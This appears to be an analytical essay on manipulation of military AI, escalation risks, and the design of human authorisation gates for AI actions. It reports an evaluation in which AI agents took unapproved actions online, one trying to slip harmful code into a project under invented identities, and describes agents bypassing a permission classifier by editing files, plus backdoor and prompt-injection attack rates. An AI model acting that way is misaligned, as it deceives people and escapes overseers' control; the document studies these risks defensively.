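According to RAND, AI systems that are vulnerable, or are only perceived to be, undermine the credibility of British defence with adversaries and allies. Deterrence works by persuading an opponent that an attack will fail or bring losses that outweigh the gains. An opponent who thinks it can blind British air defences may take more risks, and an ally who thinks so may make other arrangements for its own defence. An adversary might create this doubt with a bluff. If it claimed to have put a backdoor in a targeting model, Britain would struggle to disprove this, since testers cannot try every possible trigger.

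RAND also finds that attacks on AI may tip the balance towards offence. Saltini gives two reasons: breaking an AI system often takes less expertise and money than building one, and making a system more resistant to attack frequently reduces its performance. She adds that being able to deceive an opponent's systems could tempt one side to strike pre-emptively. The owner of a vulnerable system might feel similar pressure to use its forces before someone disables them.

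Printed patches performed poorly in RAND's field tests, and Zhang and colleagues expected defenders to repair their systems quickly. Both give some reason for doubt. However, fast repairs might also encourage an early strike. An attacker who expects a secret weakness to work only once has a reason to save it for the opening hours of a war, when it could do the most damage.

An attacker also gains less if the defender can work without the system. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, lists how far AI becomes a single point of failure among the main factors in AI-related nuclear risk. A navy that still practises tracking ships by hand would lose time if an enemy corrupted its software, but it could keep fighting.

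RAND expects wider access to the necessary technology to give non-state groups more power and make attribution harder. In the supply ship case, an armed group would not need to match either navy, because it would be using A's missile. Saltini considers such groups a tangible risk because she thinks many attacks on AI don't need great resources or expertise. That seems more plausible for attacks using false signals or planted reports than for those requiring access to a classified model. Even so, the possibility that such a group was responsible gives B another suspect to consider and A another excuse.

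### Communications shared by conventional and nuclear forces

Nuclear command systems are the people, procedures and communications that states use to warn of nuclear attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Some of the satellites, radars and relay stations they depend on also serve conventional forces. RAND warns that this overlap, known as entanglement, increases the risk of an accidental attack on nuclear command.

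Suppose B corrupts the software that routes messages across A's military network, intending only to delay orders to A's ships. The same network carries missile warnings and messages to A's nuclear submarines, which would also be delayed. A's leaders would see the disruption without knowing what B intended. A state preparing a nuclear first strike would want to cut the same links, so A's leaders might put their nuclear forces on alert or consider using them while they could still send orders. B, which thought it had carried out a limited cyber operation, would then see A's nuclear forces moving and might move its own in response.

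Corrupted information could also pass from conventional systems into nuclear ones. Saltini describes how compromised AI-enabled surveillance could mislead leaders into believing an attack is imminent. False alarms reached nuclear commands in 1979 and 1983 even without enemy tampering. A pledge to keep launch decisions in human hands would not remove this danger, because the person deciding would see the same false warning. Saltini also describes a more extreme possibility, in which failures spread through a networked force and leave a state so weak that it considers a limited nuclear strike to restore deterrence.

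SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, similarly concludes that AI can affect nuclear escalation even when it is not part of a nuclear system. AI may leave leaders less time to decide, and an opaque recommendation can bias them towards acting. A leader who does not know why the software recommends a strike will also find it hard to tell if someone has manipulated it.

Physically separate networks would protect nuclear communications from an attack on conventional ones, but they are expensive and would not filter out false reports passed on by trusted staff. RAND recommends strengthening shared communications and preparing fallback options. For British nuclear decisions, RAND's *Implications of the future information environment for the UK's nuclear strategy* (2026) calls for better tools to verify information and compare it across sources.

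### The Atlantic Council's contrary view

Kunertova argues that military AI creates no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability. Adversaries were breaking into networks, stealing secrets and jamming signals long before armies adopted machine learning, and she thinks NATO can manage much of the risk with disciplined cybersecurity and reliable power supplies. She thinks escalation depends on the physical damage, the choice of target and the number of casualties, and very little on whether AI was involved.

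She reached these conclusions in a project that NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist funded and partnered on. The project began with a review of open sources and interviews with experts. Policy specialists and academics then tested the initial assumptions at a closed, unclassified workshop in Washington, and she used the results to develop future scenarios. She does not report how many people attended the workshop.

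The workshop considered a fast, lethal attack on the Baltic region by many AI-enabled drones. Participants compared seven possible responses, including tailored nuclear weapons designed to destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse.

| Response | Participants' assessment |
|---|---|
| Diplomatic action; electronic warfare such as jamming | First choices, often used together |
| Conventional strikes; cyber operations; lasers and microwave weapons | Second choices |
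| Economic sanctions | Useful in the medium term, not immediately |
| Tailored nuclear weapons | Least probable and most escalatory; unacceptable over NATO territory |

The ranking supports Kunertova's claim that an AI-enabled attack would not by itself make nuclear use more likely. She also cites a war-game study in which attacks on large drones were less likely to cause escalation than attacks on crewed aircraft. But the participants were considering how NATO should respond to a deliberate enemy attack, and were not asked what NATO would do if its own system fired by mistake or how Moscow would interpret the strike. A group of Russian officers might also have ranked the responses differently.

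The experts thought the most likely attacks on military AI were blinding surveillance sensors, spreading misinformation that algorithms cannot fit into a pattern, damaging undersea cables, and spying on suppliers' laboratories. Most of these would leave a commander with less information, and none requires precise control over what the system recommends. The experts also judged people to be more vulnerable than the data, algorithms or computers, because attackers can deceive or manipulate people directly. If they are right, an adversary is more likely to cause confusion than to engineer a particular strike, although confusion could be enough to escalate a crisis.

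### Where the two studies meet

Despite their disagreement, Kunertova agrees with RAND that interference is hard to tell from malfunction and that this uncertainty could lead to miscalculation. She also writes that if a unit cannot operate without its AI systems, a successful attack on them may warrant a stronger response than an ordinary exchange of cyber attacks.

Her main finding even strengthens part of RAND's case. If deaths and damage drive escalation, 40 dead sailors will provoke B whether A's leaders ordered the strike or a false signal caused it. It would not matter to B whether the vulnerability was new. Good evidence that A did not intend the strike might restrain B, but such evidence is likely to be scarce, according to both studies.

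They differ more on what governments should do. RAND wants clear red lines, along with channels for talking to adversaries during an incident. Kunertova wants the allies to agree on thresholds among themselves, but would keep the precise thresholds and the workings of sensitive AI systems secret. Secrecy makes an attack harder to plan, but it also makes it harder for NATO to convince an opponent that one of its systems has been manipulated. She also proposes delegating command authority in advance so that allies can respond quickly. That might prevent paralysis, but it would leave less time to discover that the reason for responding was false.

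Both studies rest on scenarios and expert judgement, not on an observed attack that led to escalation. The same is true of much of the field. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 and Strategic Stability Risks and Opportunities* (2025), for example, came out of a one-day scenario workshop with more than 60 officials, technical experts and members of civil society. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* objects that researchers have explored AI's supposed destabilising effects only through literature reviews, imagined futures and illustrative war games. *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024), an earlier British government study, listed deep uncertainty about AI's effects among its most important findings.

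Scenarios can show that a chain of events is possible and which steps depend on human judgement, but not how likely the chain is to run to the end. In the supply ship case, someone has to deceive the system, the officer has to approve the strike, and B has to retaliate before learning the truth. If each step had a 20 percent chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence would have a 0.8 percent chance. No one has good estimates for any of these probabilities, and a crisis would probably raise all of them.

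### Chinese and Russian thinking about attacks on AI

Good public evidence of Chinese or Russian plans to attack an opponent's AI is hard to find. Kunertova notes that both countries have widely communicated their intention to field military AI, but this doesn't show that they plan to attack anyone else's. Saltini thinks adversaries are probably already working on ways to exploit weaknesses in Western military AI. Her evidence is their general record in cyberspace, including Chinese espionage and Russian interference in the 2016 US election. Neither quotes a Chinese or Russian military text on deceiving or poisoning an opponent's models.

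On Russia, Kunertova mostly discusses attacks on equipment. She writes that Russia has been developing a strike system that combines electronic warfare, drones, hypersonic missiles and low-yield nuclear warheads, and that its military thinkers are interested in laser, radio-frequency and electromagnetic weapons. Such weapons could disable the sensors and computers that AI needs, but they would not make a model give a false answer of the attacker's choosing. She also notes that Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine puts more emphasis on air attacks as grounds for nuclear use, and explicitly includes drones. This could matter a good deal if someone manipulated a NATO drone into crossing the Russian border. However, all this is part of her more pessimistic scenario, which she considers less likely than one with low escalation risks.

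The absence of published doctrine is weak evidence that no plans exist, since a state would have good reason to keep them secret. The most explicit public proposal discussed so far for poisoning an adversary's training data is American, from the Lieber Institute at West Point. Western governments do not seem to have decided how to classify such an act. Kunertova asks whether such poisoning would count as an offensive cyber operation, and leaves the question to NATO.

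## Why human authorisation is argued to be essential, and the objections

Once a manipulated system has caused a strike, the government that fired may be unable to prove that someone deceived it, and proof would not bring back the dead. It is therefore much better to catch a corrupted recommendation before anyone acts on it. The security argument for requiring a person's approval has four premises:

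1. An armed force or utility cannot rule out that an adversary has manipulated an AI system in its decision chain.
2. Testing cannot certify that every such attempt will fail.
3. The system can cause some actions that nobody can undo.
4. A person with a separate source of information is a check that the same attack may not reach.

The conclusion is that an action of this kind should go ahead only if such a person approves it.

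The premise that AI systems can be manipulated is the easiest to accept, since researchers have deceived or poisoned many kinds of AI system, and an armed force cannot show that nobody has done the same to its own systems. The other premises need more support, and the conclusion also depends on a judgement about drawbacks that the premises leave out.

### Irreversible actions and separate information

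Whether people can undo an action often depends on how soon they notice it. A utility can restart a pump that it shut down by mistake, but perhaps not before a hospital runs out of water. A commander who notices an hour before the main attack that the unit protecting it was moved by mistake may not have time to send the unit back. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article about defence, points out that a successful cancellation after an irreversible action "restores nothing". A list of actions that need approval should therefore include some that are reversible in principle but would cause harm before anyone could correct them.

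Approval adds protection only if the person giving it has access to information that the attacker has not corrupted. In the hypothetical case of the supply ship, the officer saw several sources that agreed because the attacker had falsified them to match. The officer would have been a much better check if they had also been able to call the crew of a patrol aircraft that could see the ship.

A case from 2026 suggests that human approval can stop a harmful action even when software tries to deceive the approver. According to Eurasia Review, the UK's AI Security Institute ran a cyber evaluation 122 times, and in 10 runs agents took unapproved actions online. One agent tried to insert harmful code into an open-source project, using invented identities to get the change accepted, but the project's human maintainer rejected it. However, this was a single refusal, no adversary was directing the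 agent, and the test ran without the developers' usual cyber safeguards.

Even if all four premises hold, approval may cost more than it is worth. A rough condition for a worthwhile gate is

p × c × H > D

where p is the chance that a recommendation is corrupted, c is the chance that the reviewer catches it, H is the harm it would cause, and D is the average cost of a review, including delay and any sound recommendations that the reviewer wrongly refuses. Suppose one recommendation in a thousand is corrupted and reviewers catch 40 percent of those. Then p × c is 0.0004, and the harm must be more than 2,500 times the average cost of a review. A strike on a school would pass that test easily, but an unnecessary order for spare parts would not. Nobody has a reliable figure for p, so the condition is more useful for comparing actions than for deciding exactly where to put a gate.

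People also defend human approval on legal and moral grounds. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, by a former chief AI officer of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, argues that military AI must obey the law of armed conflict, which requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* raises the problem of accountability, because the commander, operator, developer and certifying authority could each blame the others if a weapon that learns in the field hits a civilian vehicle. Tom's Hardware reports that one academic called drones that kill by themselves a theft of human dignity. These concerns would remain even if nobody could manipulate the weapon. The security argument, that human approval protects against manipulation, applies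 to power and water systems as well as weapons, but it only justifies involving a person who has some way of noticing that something is wrong.

### What tests of AI agents can establish

If testing could certify that manipulation would fail, the case for requiring human authorisation would be much weaker. Richard and colleagues examine this possibility in the most detail publicly available for agents in command and control. They say justified confidence rests on a claim about the system, evidence from tests, and an argument connecting the two. The argument concerns them most, because a test may be well run and its result accurate, yet reveal little about how the system will behave in the field.

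They screened 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 distinct testing practices. They identified eight assumptions about the system under test that underlie these practices, all of which hold less well for AI agents.

| What testers usually assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can divide behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | It puts together new sequences of actions to reach a goal |
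| They can specify the inputs in advance | It chooses its sources while running |
| The set of connected tools and platforms is fixed | The set can grow after certification |
| Repeated trials come from one stable process | Early variation carries forward and changes later steps |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes its behaviour while the software stays the same |
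| The objective stays fixed | It reorders priorities as the situation develops |
| Tests of each part predict how the whole will behave | One agent's output becomes another's input |
| An operator can understand the system and intervene in time | It is opaque and fast, and one person may supervise several |

The assumption about inputs matters most for manipulation. If an agent chooses its own sources, testers cannot know what text it will read or whether that text will contain injected instructions. The assumption that test results stay valid matters almost as much. An agent that passed its tests in March may have taken in a planted report by June, and nothing in the software records would prompt anyone to test it again.

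Statistics also limit what testing can show. If a system passes all n independent tests, testers can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 tests with no failures, the rate could still be about one in a thousand. This bound holds only for inputs like those tested, and an adversary will look for different ones.

Richard and colleagues think that testing might still support ten narrower claims if the methods mature. Three concern what the agent may do: its role has stated limits, evaluators can recognise an unsafe plan even when the final answer looks acceptable, and software checks high-consequence actions against explicit rules before they go ahead. Three concern change over time: testers can tell a real shift in behaviour from ordinary variation, trace its cause, and correct a false belief everywhere it has spread in time to help the mission. The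 last four concern groups of agents. Testers would need to confirm for the whole group what they had found about each member, observe the messages between agents, trace failures to their origin, and detect abilities or goals that appear only in the group.

The claims about groups look hardest to support. Richard and colleagues cite research in which seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents had reported effects smaller than the normal variation between runs. The claim about explicit rules is more promising. A program outside the model can block any strike order that lacks a valid approval, and testers can check that program without predicting what the model will do. This makes an authorisation gate easier to certify than the agent behind it, although testing the gate doesn't show whether the approver will decide well.

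Some evidence about how an AI agent behaves can come only from using it. Richard and colleagues therefore want armed forces to keep renewing the decision to field an agent, set conditions under which old test results expire, and name someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

The study reviewed only public documents, so classified programmes may already have filled some of the gaps it found. Its interviews were with about a dozen experts whom the researchers found through personal contacts. The researchers ran no experiments, and their conclusion that established methods would struggle is mostly inferred from the properties of agents. They excluded older machine learning and language models that keep no memory between requests, so the case against certifying an image classifier rests instead on the huge number of possible backdoor triggers and attackers' ability to adapt.

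Most importantly for the security argument, Richard and colleagues did not assess human supervision. They list an operator's ability to intervene among the assumptions that agents weaken, but leave testing this to future research. Their study is therefore good evidence that testing cannot certify safety, but it does not support the premise that a person is an effective check. If anything, it gives some reason to doubt that a person can be one without special preparation.

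### When there is no time to ask

Missile defence is the hardest case for anyone who wants a person to approve every irreversible action. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 20 kilometres away, approaching at one kilometre a second. If the radar needs 5 seconds to confirm the track and the interceptor needs 10 to reach the missile at a safe distance, an officer has 5 seconds to understand the alert and decide. If the officer takes longer, the missile could sink the ship, and the sailors' deaths would be as irreversible as a mistaken launch. Cyber defence can leave even less time, because malicious software may spread while an analyst is reading the first warning.

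According to an article in Eurasia Review, human intervention can protect people only if there is time to detect the problem, decide what to do, intervene and confirm that it worked before unacceptable harm occurs. Where events move too fast for this, the article concludes, people must set limits in advance and enforce them through mechanisms that the AI cannot rewrite. This concedes much of the objection, because nobody then approves each individual shot.

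The concession covers fewer actions than it may seem to. In cyber defence, if software disconnects an infected laptop, staff can reverse that in minutes, so the security argument does not require prior approval for it. The argument does apply to a counter-attack on a foreign network, but that rarely has to happen within seconds.

Some air defence systems may also leave time for a person to authorise the strike. RBC-Ukraine's *Украинские дроны получили режим "Терминатор"* describes ALITA, a Ukrainian battery in development that will have 64 interceptor drones on 16 launch platforms. The interceptors can take off automatically when the system detects a threat, but an operator will give the final command to ram or explode. At its top speed of 450 kilometres an hour, an interceptor takes 80 seconds to fly 10 kilometres, which is long enough for someone to look at a camera image or check for friendly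 aircraft.

However, the battery will need only two people. If all 64 interceptors flew at once and the two operators had to decide about every target within those 80 seconds, each would have 2.5 seconds per decision. An operator could therefore have real control over the response to a single intruder but almost none during a mass attack. An adversary who knew this might send a large wave of decoys to overwhelm the operators.

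If a system fires without waiting for human authorisation, an adversary can trigger it by deceiving its sensors. Kunertova warns that speed can also put its user at a disadvantage, because compressed timelines can create cognitive problems for commanders. A ship's crew under missile attack may have to accept these risks, but a headquarters choosing which building to bomb next week does not.

### When the link to the operator fails

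A drone that needs human approval just before it strikes becomes useless if the enemy jams its radio link, and the enemy has most reason to do so at that moment. The link also gives attackers another target, since someone who could forge the approval message would not need to deceive the model.

Armed forces already have a partial answer to jamming, which is to have a person choose a particular target before the link fails. Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* describes earlier drones that could then navigate by themselves and complete the strike despite jamming. This works well for a bridge, which does not move, but less well for a vehicle, because a drone that loses the approved lorry may mistake a similar one for it.

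The designers must also decide what a drone should do if its link fails before anyone has approved a target. It could return, land or destroy itself in an empty area, though the mission would then fail. If it instead starts choosing its own targets, an enemy can remove the human from the decision by switching on a jammer. An enemy who had placed decoys beside a civilian building might want to do this. Loss of contact therefore seems a poor reason to give a weapon more freedom.

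### Drones in Ukraine that reportedly attacked without an operator

Two sets of reports in 2026 described drones that had no link to an operator when they attacked. The first concerned a Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) records that the test became public through a New Scientist article of 10 June 2026. The source was Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center.

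RBC-Ukraine, citing Ars Technica, reports that ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to the front in about ten minutes. They then entered a "Terminator" mode, meant to find and attack any enemy object in a set area. Nobody watched the attack, but drones with human pilots later found a destroyed truck and the bodies of several Russian soldiers.

The claim that autonomous drones killed people is therefore an inference. *Potrjeno* (2026), from the Slovenian news site Siol, says that the Ukrainians concluded the autonomous drones were responsible because the scenes closely resembled those left by ordinary Ukrainian drones. But on an active front, ordinary drones could have left the same scenes. The reports also differ on the equipment. *Potrjeno* says that the drones had no video cameras, whereas RBC-Ukraine mentions only the lack of a live link or recording, which is easier to reconcile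 with drones that recognised targets by themselves. Kokhanovskyy said that his company had not made the drones, so he was not directly advertising its products. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) sensibly qualifies its account with "if confirmed".

The second set of reports has more physical evidence. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that relied on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found cameras and small Nvidia computers in the drones, but no antennas for contact with an operator. The data was unencrypted, so the investigators could read the stored terrain images and the code for recognising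 targets. They believe an operator chose the petrol station and the drone was meant to pick a final target there, such as a propane tank.

All the investigators and officials in this account were Ukrainian. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the reporters did photograph computers in two recovered drones, and that Nvidia confirmed the model. But Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the civilians does not appear in the New York Times article. The evidence that Russia fielded such drones is therefore stronger than the public evidence about the drone that killed the civilians.

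Tom's Hardware reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. In The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies calls the incident the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians. Her description can be accurate even though the software did not select the victims. A pilot might have avoided the wall, although pilots also crash drones.

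The two accounts are evidence that armed forces can remove the final approval and have reportedly done so. Neither involves an adversary manipulating a drone, so they give little idea of how such drones would perform against deliberate deception.

### Opponents without gates

States may remove human approval because they fear that their opponents will. If two forces are otherwise equal, the one that waits for approval may lose its launchers before it can use them. In March 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said that "the future of war is autonomy" and that better data would bring faster decisions on the battlefield (Antena 3, *Războiul viitorului*, 2026). The necessary hardware is also cheap. The type of computer found in the Russian drones starts at $249, according to Tom's Hardware, and resellers offer it although Nvidia does not sell it in Russia (Ruberry, *Fully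 autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, 2026).

How much human authorisation slows a force down depends on how long the other steps take. If finding and striking a target takes 60 minutes, including 2 for approval, removing the approval saves about 3 percent of the time. If AI reduces the whole process to 3 minutes, the same 2-minute approval takes up two thirds of it. The objection that authorisation is too slow therefore becomes stronger as the other steps get faster, and commanders may see the officer who approves strikes as the main obstacle.

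One reply is that a force without gates is easier to exploit. If its drones attack anything that resembles a launcher, an opponent can waste them on decoys or turn them against the force's own vehicles. Kunertova also describes a future in which states overestimate the near-term benefits of military AI and race for "phantom AI advantages" that make everyone less secure. These replies do not fully answer the objection, because a force without gates may accept losing many drones if they are cheap, and may not care much about the civilians they kill.

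Few countries have more reason than Ukraine to want faster weapons, and competition has so far weakened its commitment to human approval but not ended it. Officials said that Ukraine bans AI from making the final decision to attack, and they present the ban as a way to reduce friendly fire and civilian deaths. *Potrjeno* and Tom's Hardware describe a ban on autonomous attacks on people, while RBC-Ukraine describes a broader ban on AI in the final stage of destroying any target. The difference matters because Fedorov said that Ukraine had recently tested fully autonomous drones against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Tom's Hardware also reports that officials were discussing looser rules with defence companies.

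### Approval that only shifts the blame

Some critics think that requiring human authorisation can do more harm than good. An officer with ten seconds and one screen will approve almost everything, and after a disaster the institution can use that approval to blame the officer for a decision that the software effectively made. The requirement also makes the institution feel safe enough to use the software more widely.

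Richard and colleagues describe how this could happen with a system that continually proposes new tasks for military units. The system's rate of output, not the number of staff, determines how many proposals each officer receives, so officers have the least time when the fighting is most intense. Approval rates rise both as the system becomes more reliable and as approval becomes a habit, so a rate of 99 percent could mean either that the proposals are excellent or that nobody is reading them. Richard and colleagues recommend recording how often operators reject proposals and why.

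This objection succeeds against many arrangements called human approval, including any in which the approver sees only the output of the suspect system. It is less effective against the security argument, which calls for a person with separate information. That person also needs enough time and the practical power to refuse. Eurasia Review adds that whoever is responsible for suspending an unsafe operation needs access to the controls and a rehearsed way to recover, and that "no approval document substitutes for either". Experiments are needed to establish how often reviewers catch false recommendations under good conditions. If reviewers almost never do, the objection would also defeat better-designed approval arrangements.

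### Spending the money on the system instead

Reviewers and the separate sensors and communications they need cost money. An armed force might protect more people by spending the same amount on cleaner data and more secure models. The former official writing in The Cipher Brief during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic comes close to this view, arguing that "high quality is the only true form of safety". The article calls for statistical testing of each model for each use, and for specialised tools instead of general-purpose models.

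More secure AI systems do reduce the value of a human authorisation gate. If an adversary corrupts 10 recommendations a year and reviewers catch half, the gate stops 5. If better security cuts the number of corrupted recommendations to 5, the same gate stops only 2 or 3 at the same cost. Past some point, another pair of reviewers would be a waste of money.

But an accurate system can still be vulnerable to attack. Backdoored models perform normally until the trigger appears, and more capable language models were only slightly better at resisting planted instructions in the 2026 competition. A human reviewer can also catch attacks that the security team did not anticipate, because the reviewer looks at the proposed action and does not need to know how the attacker caused it. Even the Cipher Brief article rules out ever giving an AI system the keys to nuclear silos, which suggests that a system's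 quality alone is not enough when the potential harm is sufficiently great.

Kunertova's finding that people are more vulnerable than the technology is a better argument for the objection, because requiring human authorisation gives the attacker a new person to target. The requirement should not make a corrupted recommendation more likely to go through, because the attacker must deceive the approver as well as manipulate the system. But an attacker could also persuade the approver to refuse a sound recommendation, which might be just as damaging in air defence.

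### Advance authorisation and manipulation within its bounds

There is a middle position between approving each attack and approving none. A commander can authorise a system in advance to attack certain targets in a certain place for a limited time, and the system then acts by itself within those bounds. It may attack an object x at time t only if

place(x) ∈ A, t₁ ≤ t ≤ t₂ and type(x) ∈ T

where A is the permitted area, t₁ and t₂ are the start and end times, and T is the set of permitted target types. A ship's captain might authorise the interception of fast incoming missiles within 20 kilometres for the next hour. Advance authorisation answers much of the objection from speed, and also suits weapons that lose their links.

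Both reports from Ukraine describe a loose form of human authorisation. The quadcopters had a set area but could attack any enemy object they found there. The Russian drone was sent to a particular petrol station, and its code limited the kinds of object it would attack. A person had therefore made some of the decisions in each case. In Zaporizhzhia, much of the danger came from the badly chosen location, because an explosion at a petrol station in a city would endanger people nearby even if the drone attacked only propane tanks.

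Manipulation remains possible because the machine can check only its own estimates of where it is, what time it is and what it has found against its authorised limits. The estimate of target type is probably the easiest to corrupt. Tom's Hardware reports that people in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the drones' image recognition. They did so to protect themselves, but an adversary could instead make a harmless object look like a permitted target. The machine would then attack something that nobody had approved, while its records showed an attack within the authorised limits.

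False navigation signals can defeat the limit on place. A drone whose navigation system places it ten kilometres too far north may attack outside the permitted area without detecting any violation. The Russian drones could avoid satellite signals by comparing the ground with stored images, but an intruder who altered those images before launch might misdirect them. The limit on time is harder to defeat if the drone carries its own clock. Physical limits are stronger still. A drone that flies at 90 kilometres an hour on a ten-minute battery cannot reach anything more than 15 kilometres away, even if it has miscalculated its position.

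A cautious commander should therefore assume that the machine may misidentify everything it detects, and approve the bounds only if the worst possible attack within them would be acceptable. An interceptor fired at a false target would be wasted over open sea with no civilian traffic, but near an airport it could destroy an airliner. By this standard, a commander could allow the machine much freedom against missiles approaching a warship and very little against vehicles in a town.

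The bounds set for a weapon can also become unsafe without any deception, for example if refugees enter the area after launch. Homeland Security Newswire calls for reliable ways to intervene and deactivate such weapons, in addition to limits on where and when they operate. Eurasia Review warns that an order withdrawing authority must reach every process still acting on that authority, and describes a hypothetical logistics system that confirms an order to stop while one of its agents keeps working through another service. A drone without a communications link cannot receive such an order, so its commander has to rely on a short time limit set before launch.

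## How an authorisation gate is built

An authorisation gate withholds the means of acting from an AI system until a person with the authority to do so has approved that particular action. An officer who clicks "approve" may instead be using only a confirmation button, in which case the software may still be able to act without a response, change the action after the click, or determine what the officer sees beforehand.

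Tallam cites a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose permission system fell short of this. The system uses a classifier to judge whether an action is authorised, but in the test 36.8 percent of the actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because the agent made those changes by editing files. The system also let through 81 percent of the actions it should have stopped. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so these rates may be higher than in ordinary use.

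### Permissions enforced outside the model

A gate needs a program, separate from the AI model, that receives every proposed action and can block it. In a targeting system, this program would sit between the planning software and the network that carries orders to the firing unit. Only it would hold the electronic keys that the network accepts. If the planning software had its own keys, a manipulated AI model could bypass the gate.

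The model should not write the rules that this program enforces. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested several defences in which the agent's own model writes a policy or plan and ordinary code enforces it. They used 15 freely available models, most of them small. When the model wrote a list of permissions for each task, attacks succeeded on 14 of the 15 models. Within one family, the attack success rate rose from 3 percent for the smallest model to 14.2 percent for the largest, because the larger models followed planted instructions more readily and their permission lists did not make up for this.

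Xu and colleagues were promoting a rival design, and their models were all much smaller than the leading commercial ones. But when *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) tested the same permission-list defence with OpenAI's much more capable GPT-4.1, 7.1 percent of attacks still succeeded.

### Approval of one exact action

The approver should approve a complete description of the action. For a strike, this would include the coordinates, the weapon, the unit and the permitted time. Software can convert the description into a short code with a hash function, H, which produces a completely different code if even one digit changes. The approver's device signs the code. The gate then calculates the code again from the order it receives, and lets the order through only if

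H(order received) = H(order approved)

and the approval has not expired and nobody has withdrawn or already used it. If the planning software changes the coordinates after the officer has signed, the codes no longer match and the officer must approve the new order.

This protects the officer only if the screen is accurate. An AI system that controlled the display could show one set of coordinates and submit another for signature, so the signing device should produce its own display from the data it is about to sign.

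A rule meant to require human approval can easily end up requiring only a request for it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), written partly by researchers at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, describes a program that checks an agent's plan before the agent does anything. One of its rules, for agents that defend computer networks, calls for human approval before the agent isolates a computer, blocks an address or disables an account. As tested, a plan passes if it requests approval at any point before the action. The rule does not check that anyone said yes, or that the request concerned the same computer. Nobody has answered yet when the plan is checked, so a gate has to check the answer when the agent is about to act.

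A moving lorry has no fixed coordinates, so the officer could instead approve an attack on one tracked lorry within a small area. The software might still confuse that lorry with another.

### Evidence, records and withdrawal

The approver's separate information should arrive by a route that the AI system does not control, such as a camera feed straight to the officer's screen. If the planning software chose which clip to attach to its recommendation, a manipulated system could attach an old one. A written summary may also repeat a planted instruction, so that text meant for the model deceives the approver, as Tallam and Miller (2025) warn in *Operationalizing CaMeL*.

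The designers must also decide what the gate does if the separate evidence does not arrive. Eurasia Review argues that an organisation should not keep operating just because it cannot prove that anything is wrong, and that uncertainty should reduce what the AI system may do. A gate built on this principle would refuse the action. An enemy could therefore block the action by jamming the camera feed, so the principle suits planned strikes better than air defence.

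Investigators need a record that the AI system cannot rewrite. Eurasia Review wants the record to come from the systems that grant permissions, carry out actions and register their effects, because a model's own account cannot establish that its behaviour was authorised. One common method links the entries in a chain:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Each new code, hᵢ, depends on the previous code and the new entry. If someone alters an old entry, every later code stops matching. An intruder who controlled the whole log could recalculate all the codes, so a separate system should regularly receive a copy of the latest one. This makes tampering detectable but does not prevent it.

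Withdrawing authority is simplest when every action has to pass through the gate. The commander cancels the approval there, and even agents that never receive the cancellation can no longer act on the approval. If agents carry their own permissions, the cancellation has to reach each of them. Tallam cites a protocol that can do this within a second, but an agent taking ten actions per second could still take up to ten more in that time. Eurasia Review recommends that defence programmes measure how long withdrawal takes across the whole system, and warns against relying on the average because a few slow cases could miss a safety deadline.

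### Nuclear weapons as an older model

Armed forces have used strict gates on nuclear weapons for decades. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its critical controls. Each person must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong. In the launch centres for American Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn their switches at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

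A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon that prevents the weapon from arming until someone enters the correct code. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, partly because it was worried about the security of its weapons in Europe. The people guarding the weapon do not have the code, which comes from higher authority when use is approved. Later versions lock up after too many wrong attempts.

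These measures closely match some parts of a gate for AI. The lock enforces permission outside the crew, so persuading the crew does not open it. Under the two-person rule, an attacker who corrupts or deceives one officer must still corrupt or deceive a second.

These safeguards are much weaker against deception further up the chain of command. If a false warning convinced a president that an attack was coming, the codes would be genuine and both officers would be right to treat the order as valid. The lock also does not check where the weapon is aimed. Copying the nuclear model for AI would therefore protect well against an agent acting without approval, but not against an approver who believed a false report. A second officer who had read the same AI summary would add little protection.

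For many years, the US Navy did not put such locks on its submarine missiles, partly because a crew that had lost contact with its commanders could not have received the code to unlock them. Designers of armed drones face a similar choice when they decide what a drone may do after an enemy jams its communications link.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

A gate works better if fewer corrupted proposals reach it. Filters and training reduce the chance that a model obeys planted text. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, prevents planted text from adding steps to an agent's plan even if a model obeys it.

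As Nikolaou and colleagues describe it, CaMeL uses two language models. The planning model receives the user's request but none of the outside material, and writes a short program listing the steps. The reading model extracts information from the outside material but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each piece of information came from, and checks it against fixed rules before using a tool.

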